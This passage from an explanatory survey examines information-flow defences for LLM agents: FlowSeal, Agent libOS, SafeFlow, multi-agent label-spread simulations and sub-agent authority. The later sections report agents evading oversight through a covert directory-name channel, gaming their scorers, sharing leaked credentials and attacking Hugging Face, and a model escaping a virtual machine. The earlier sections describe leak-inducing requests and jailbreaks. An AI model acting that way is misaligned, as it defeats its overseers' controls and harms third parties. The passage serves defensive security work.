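Another option is to have a second model judge each release. Shim, Karim and colleagues tested this in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), using assistants that hold one person's secrets while dealing with other people. In their main example, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his former wife, Emily, wants to learn it.

In one attack, Emily shares a page of true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing about Mark, but Emily can tell which statements are true because they remain on the page. This is an implicit flow caused by a request that looks like routine office work. Emily does not use prompt injection.

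Shim and colleagues built a defence called FlowSeal. It keeps a list of sensitive records and their owners and tracks which records the agent has read. Before the agent can write to someone the owner has not approved, FlowSeal sends the relevant records and the proposed text to a separate model. This model cannot see the agent's conversation and may answer only SAFE or BLOCKED.

The researchers compared FlowSeal with a detailed prompt that told the agent to check identities and obtain consent before answering requests for information. The table shows the share of sensitive items that leaked, as judged by another model.

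| Attack | Consent prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Invite the agent to fill in its part of a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Ask the agent to delete false entries from a list | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Split the request and the disclosure between email and a shared page | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The consent prompt failed because the agent often did not recognise these as requests for information, so it never began the consent procedure. FlowSeal checks every write to an unapproved person, however the agent interprets the task. Agents with FlowSeal also completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for those with the prompt.

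Shim and colleagues prove that no content derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised person unless the checking model wrongly answers SAFE. When they replaced the model with a rule that always answered SAFE, 24.9% of items leaked in the shared-page attack. A rule that always answered BLOCKED reduced leaks to 1.3%, but the agent completed no harmless tasks. Limiting leaks while still completing useful work therefore depends on the model's judgement, which the proof does not guarantee.

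An attacker could try to deceive that model too, because the text it judges may include words the attacker wrote, even though it does not see the conversation. The three attacks in the table were designed to mislead the agent rather than the checker. Shim and colleagues report that paraphrased secrets sometimes got past the checker, and suggest that an attacker might split a fact across several messages that each look harmless. Their tests exclude prompt injection.

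FlowSeal can also withhold information that the owner wants to share. In another test, the owner always consented when asked, but agents with FlowSeal disclosed only 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for agents with the other four defences tested. Shim and colleagues attribute this to agents with FlowSeal asking for consent less often. That explains only part of the difference, because these agents also disclosed less per request.

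### Releases that work only once

Zhang's Agent libOS leaves these decisions to a person but makes each approval very narrow. When an agent wants to send sensitive data to a recipient that is not automatically cleared to receive it, a person can grant a one-time release. The release applies only to:

- the agent process and operation that requested it
- one recipient
- the exact content
- particular versions of the source data, with their labels
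- the current task, until a deadline

If a person approves the Project X summary and the agent then changes even one word, the release no longer applies. Sending the approved summary does not change the labels on the emails it came from, so each later message needs its own check. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the system sent the message, the system treats the release as used and does not resend the message automatically.

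The release cannot exceed the maximum secrecy level the operator has set for the recipient, and it cannot make untrusted data count as trusted. Permanently lowering a label requires a separate right, which the model's ordinary tools cannot request.

A hurried approval can therefore release only one message, whereas an "always allow" answer in SEAgent creates a permanent exception. But narrower approvals mean more requests, which may make people less careful. Zhang's tests do not measure how people respond to these requests.

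Agent libOS can also use a model to assess some requests, though this feature is off by default. In one mode, the system automatically permits certain low-risk actions, such as reading a file or comparing two versions, if they satisfy all its fixed rules. The model can veto this automatic permission or refer the request to a person, but it cannot approve a request that fails the rules.

An attacker who deceives this model can at most remove an extra check on a low-risk action, whereas deceiving FlowSeal's model can release a secret, because an answer of SAFE is enough to let the message through. However, the veto in Agent libOS does not apply to one-time releases that a person grants, so the model cannot stop a release if someone misleads that person into granting it.

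### What a proof about the harness leaves out

A noninterference proof takes the labels on the inputs as given. If a company labels a confidential report as public, an LLMbda program can post the report without violating the theorem. The proof also does not establish that the policy is right. The developer has to put an `assert` with the correct limit in every tool that can cause harm or send data out. If the developer forgets the check in a tool that looks up network addresses, the route that attackers used with `ping` could remain open.

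The theorem does not count the model's provider as an observer. When an LLMbda program sends a secret to a model, the conversation becomes secret, but a company that runs the model on its own computers still receives the text. Agent libOS treats the model service as a recipient and checks whether the service is allowed to receive the data.

Timing can also leak information. An agent that works longer when a report contains bad news may reveal that news to anyone who can see when its next message arrives. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and network packet size from their analysis. LLMbda's theorem covers a program's final results but not how long the program takes to produce them.

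Real tools create a related problem because their effects are visible before the program finishes. A program could send numbered messages and stop when the number matches a secret, letting an observer read the secret from the last message. *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (2008), which Sands co-wrote, analyses this kind of leak. In LLMbda's model, tools change only data inside the program, so a run that stops early produces no result for the observer to see.

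Nor does the proof make the model's answers correct. A reader model may misread an invoice even when every label is right.

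## Delegation and communication among several agents

LLMbda's theorem covers a single program that controls every conversation with a model. Many systems run several agents side by side, each with its own context and tools, much as an operating system runs several processes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) calls security in such systems non-compositional, because agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system. The agents can influence each other through messages or shared resources such as a file store. A designer must therefore decide which tools and data each agent gets, and which agents can influence each other.

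### What a sub-agent should inherit

When an agent hands part of its work to a sub-agent, it should pass on only authority it already has, and only as much as the work requires. If A(p) is the set of operations the parent may perform and A(c) is the set its child may perform, then

A(c) ⊆ A(p).

Zhang's Agent libOS enforces this rule, and an explicit refusal overrides any permission. Messages between agents also keep their labels, so a parent agent that has read a secret can't remove the secret's label by passing the text to a sub-agent and taking back the answer.

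Permission sets have to cover the arguments of each tool call as well as the choice of tool. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a gym-booking agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each action to a particular person and resource, and narrowing authority at every step in a chain of agents.

Current agents often don't restrict the privileges of their sub-agents. In tests by Li and colleagues, sub-agents had the same file access as their parents. Ordinary programs have had a similar problem. MIT CSAIL's *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms* explains that traditional Unix systems make it hard to reduce a program's privileges or to give a confined program access to just a few files. Capsicum, which adds capabilities to Unix, helps developers split a program into parts and reduce the privileges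 of those most exposed to attack. In a group of agents, the most exposed are those that read web pages and email from strangers.

The subset rule doesn't stop a sub-agent from asking a more powerful agent for help, as the search agent did when it had the smart lock agent open the front door. A harness could prevent this by checking each request against the authority of every agent in the chain that led to it:

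A(request) = A(a₁) ∩ A(a₂) ∩ … ∩ A(aₙ).

The search agent had no right to open the door, so the request would fail. But checking the requester's rights would also stop a planner with no tools from giving work to specialists. To avoid this, the planner could hold a capability for one particular operation and pass it on with the request. The search agent would have no capability for the door, so its request would still fail.

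### Who sent a message

Delegation also depends on identifying who sent a request. An operating system's kernel tracks which process sent a message and can attach that identity itself. In a message between agents, the sender's name is often just part of the text, so anyone who can write the text can use any name.

Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes how OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board. The agents made some edits under the name of a site administrator. One account name differed from the administrator's only in a Cyrillic letter that looks almost identical to the Latin "e".

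A harness can identify a message's sender from the channel the message arrived on, or from a cryptographic signature made with a key that the models cannot access. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that authentication establishes where something came from, not whether it is safe or correct. An agent that has read a hostile email can pass on the attacker's instructions in a correctly authenticated message. The receiving harness therefore needs the message's labels as well as the sender's identity.

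### One agent or two

A small example shows how dividing the tools affects these labels. Suppose a user wants the manager to receive a summary of two confidential reports on Project X, and wants a room booked for the launch in whichever quarter the reports predict. The task takes six tool calls:

- two to read the reports
- one to email the manager
- three to search for rooms, open a venue's page and book

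The manager may see the reports, but the policy blocks any call to an outside website from a secret context.

A single agent has to read the reports first, because the booking depends on them. Its context is then secret, so the policy blocks all three calls to outside websites.

Suppose an inside agent has the report and email tools, and an outside agent has the web tools. If the inside agent sends the quarter in an ordinary message, the message carries the secret label into the outside agent's context, and the policy then blocks the same three calls. Dividing the tools between agents helps only if the harness restricts the channel to a choice among four quarters and someone with the authority declassifies that choice.

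| | One agent | Two agents, ordinary messages | Two agents, restricted channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that read secrets or run in a secret context | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Calls blocked | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Secret information the outside agent can use | None, since its calls fail | None, since its calls fail | At most log₂ 4 = 2 bits |

The venue learns the quarter of the launch, so the person who authorises the release must accept this disclosure. If the booking did not depend on the reports, the agents would need no channel in that direction, and dividing the tools would be enough.

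The division also limits the harm prompt injection can do. Hostile text on a venue's page reaches only the outside agent, which has neither the reports nor the email tool. If that agent can reply only "booked" or "not booked", it cannot pass the text on to the inside agent. An attacker could still make the outside agent book the wrong room or falsely report success.

### Simulating larger arrangements

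Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied how labels spread through larger groups. They used a simulator that runs no language model. It treats agents as points in a graph and the channels between them as lines, and works as follows:

1. It generates a random task of up to 20 tool calls, some of which need the results of others, and assigns each call to one agent.
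2. It marks some of the calls as sensitive. An agent that makes a sensitive call gets a high-sensitivity label.
3. It runs the calls in an order that respects their dependencies, and sends each result along the shortest path to the agent that needs it.
4. Every agent that receives or relays a labelled result takes on the label and keeps it. The simulator has no declassification.

The researchers take the number of channels as a measure of security cost, because someone has to monitor each one. They measure lost utility as

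L = high-sensitivity tool calls / all tool calls.

A call counts as high-sensitivity if it introduces the label or the agent making it already has the label. In the Project X example, L is 100% for one agent and 50% for two agents with the restricted channel.

Some of this loss comes from the task and some from the arrangement of the agents. To separate the two, the researchers subtract the loss in an ideal arrangement, where the only channels are direct ones between agents that need each other's results. They call the remainder the excess loss.

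They compared several arrangements of five working agents, simulating 10 million runs of each. With four sensitive calls out of 20, the approximate excess loss was:

| Arrangement | Channels | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Star: all messages pass through an additional central agent | 5 | 5 percentage points |
| Hierarchy: messages pass through additional managers and a supervisor | 7 | 4 percentage points |
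| Ring: each agent has two neighbours | 5 | 3 percentage points |
| Mesh: every agent can reach every other directly | 10 | None |

The difference arises because the central agent in a star takes on the label of any sensitive result it relays and can then spread that label to other agents. Across nine arrangements, denser channels went with less lost utility (a correlation of −0.96). This seems to count against the common design in which one coordinator passes work to specialists, though the simulator assumes that a coordinator takes on the label of everything it relays. A coordinator that handled only variable names, as the planner in Fides can, would not take on those labels.

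Adding agents reduced the loss because each new context kept some labels apart from the others. However, a mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 channels, so going from five agents to 20 raises the number from 10 to 190. As a compromise, Gregory and colleagues suggest connecting agents at random, with a probability of 0.3 for each pair, which on average gives 70% fewer channels than a mesh. But the five-agent example they tested happened to have 70% of the mesh's channels rather than 30%, so its good result does not show that the sparser arrangement works.

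Confining sensitive tools to particular agents reduced the loss in every arrangement tested. For example, a company could give one banking agent all the tools that read financial data, so that other agents acquire the label only when they need the banking agent's results. The excess loss rose, however, because the loss fell even more in the ideal arrangement than in the others.

No arrangement removed all the loss, and the researchers conclude that agents also need declassification. Part of the remaining loss follows from the definition of L. If 10 of 20 calls are sensitive, L cannot fall below 50%, even if the policy permits all 10. L therefore measures how far labels spread, not how many tasks fail. The cost measure is also crude because it counts a yes/no channel the same as a free-text channel.

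### Holding back actions with SafeFlow

Even when each agent has few tools, several agents can together carry out a user's harmful request. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to read a configuration file, extract an access token and email it to an outsider. One agent reads the file, another rewrites the contents and a third prepares the email. Each step could be part of legitimate work, so checking one agent at a time may miss the theft.

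SafeFlow uses seven labels of three kinds:

| Kind | What the labels mark |
|---|---|
| Source | Sensitive data; credentials such as passwords |
| Sink | Sending data outside; running code; running privileged commands; destructive changes |
| Control | Input that could override the planner or other components that direct the work |

In SafeFlow, a model labels the user's request, and ordinary code copies the labels along every delegation and message. When an agent attempts a risky action, such as sending an email outside, SafeFlow prepares the action but holds it until the other steps have been processed. It then applies fixed rules to the whole path. It blocks the action if protected data would leave the system or if untrusted content has reached the planner. Otherwise, it releases the action only if the task requires it and the target is authorised.

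In the example, SafeFlow discards the prepared email because the path to it begins with a credential. A model can identify evidence for these decisions, but it cannot remove a label or approve the release. The rules are less clear about legitimate disclosures, such as sending payroll records to an outside accountant. The main rule blocks any path from protected data to an outside recipient, but the paper's discussion of false alarms suggests allowing some of these paths when the task requires them.

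Dai and colleagues tested SafeFlow on 440 harmful tasks from four benchmarks, covering prompt injection, harmful requests, risky code and misuse of websites. They also reworded the tasks with jailbreaks, phrasings meant to get past a model's safety training, and tried attacks designed to hide the path from source to sink.

| Test | Attack success: undefended | Attack success: SafeFlow |
|---|---|---|
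| Original tasks | 69.3% | 12.7% |
| Strongest of four jailbreak methods | 85.5% | 32.3% |
| Attacks that hide the path, average of three | 85.9% | 22.7% |

Agents completed 88.9% to 92.4% of harmless tasks with SafeFlow, compared with 93.6% to 96.5% without it, depending on the benchmark. The best of three other defences let through 27.5% of the original attacks. That defence examined only prompts and pending actions, while SafeFlow also used the messages between agents.

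When Dai and colleagues let only three of the seven labels pass from one agent to another, the attack success rate rose from 12.7% to 22.8%.

The fixed rules still depend on labels and records that a model helps to produce. If the model does not recognise a file as sensitive, the path has no protected source and the rules may allow the action. Fides avoids this weakness when its tools label data by source, because the wording of the data then cannot affect the label. But Fides trusts the user, whereas SafeFlow can stop a harmful request from the user.

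SafeFlow also needs trusted software around each tool to record what the agents do. It cannot track data through a channel this software does not record.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Such a channel was central to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a shared package service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first known note there in May, asking others for a missing file. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage, which erased the messages. The agents soon resumed communicating by encoding messages in directory names. These names are meant to identify storage locations, but they are free text that one agent can write and another can read.

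*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to deceive the software that scored them. By sharing discoveries and dividing the work, they achieved things that a single agent probably could not have.

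In the terms of Gregory and colleagues' simulation, OpenAI intended there to be no channels between agents, but the package service created a star with itself at the centre. The network rules restricted each agent's own connections, but no rule covered what one agent could leave in the service for another to read.

Some agents first noticed the others because the service's cache of recently fetched packages showed what the other agents had requested. Even an ordinary package request could therefore carry a signal, so preventing agents from uploading files would not have been enough. Giving each sandbox its own cache would close this route but require downloading the same packages many times.

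The agents also treated text as a source of authority. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system because it considered this outside its task. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation, although the second had no right to give it. Other agents refused to take part, so the models' judgement prevented some harmful actions but did not reliably stop the group.

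The agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally exposed on the internet, and shared them on the message board. Unlike one of Hardy's capabilities, such a credential is a string of characters that works for anyone who copies it, so any agent that read the board could gain authority that its parent had never had. A check on what each agent inherited would not have covered these credentials.

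A similar process could affect agents that belong to different people. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026, quoted in Willison, 2026) compares it to a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself between computers. Hostile text takes over one agent, which then passes the text to the next through email, workplace chat or shared documents. A harness could interrupt this by labelling shared text as untrusted and preventing any agent that has read it from writing to other agents. But the same rule would stop an assistant from answering ordinary email without approval.

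### Can confinement hold a capable model?

One objection to all these mechanisms is that a sufficiently capable agent will find a weakness in whatever confines it. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes an account of a test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model specialised in computer security, escaped from a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to isolate the software inside it. The testers concluded that standard virtual machines have too many features an attacker can exploit, and even giving the machine a display added to the risk.

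*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the Hugging Face incident resulted from failures to apply known principles. The restrictions on internet access did not cover requests that the package service made for the agents, so mediation was incomplete. The shared storage let information flow between sandboxes that should have been separate. The agents needed access only to fetch packages, but that access also let them reach the rest of the internet, which violated least privilege. The paper concludes that the incident does not show that containment is inherently ineffective.

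This reply explains the message board well, because a rule against sharing data between sandboxes would have covered it. It is less convincing about the later stages, when the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service and gained administrator rights over it. An attacker who controls the service can switch off any rule it enforces. The paper accepts that containment is difficult when it depends on large, general-purpose services. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse completely is meant to avoid this dependence.

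Designers can also limit what an agent gains by taking over a service. If the package service had contained only approved packages and had no internet connection, controlling it would not have given the agents a route to the internet. OpenAI says it has since added network controls intended to prevent a single compromised service from opening access to the internet.

The company also reports that using ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure during these tests. But Wijk and colleagues note that the tests involved tens of thousands of agents. As with repeated prompt injections, even a small chance of failure adds up over that many attempts. With a shared message board, one agent that found a way out could tell all the others how.
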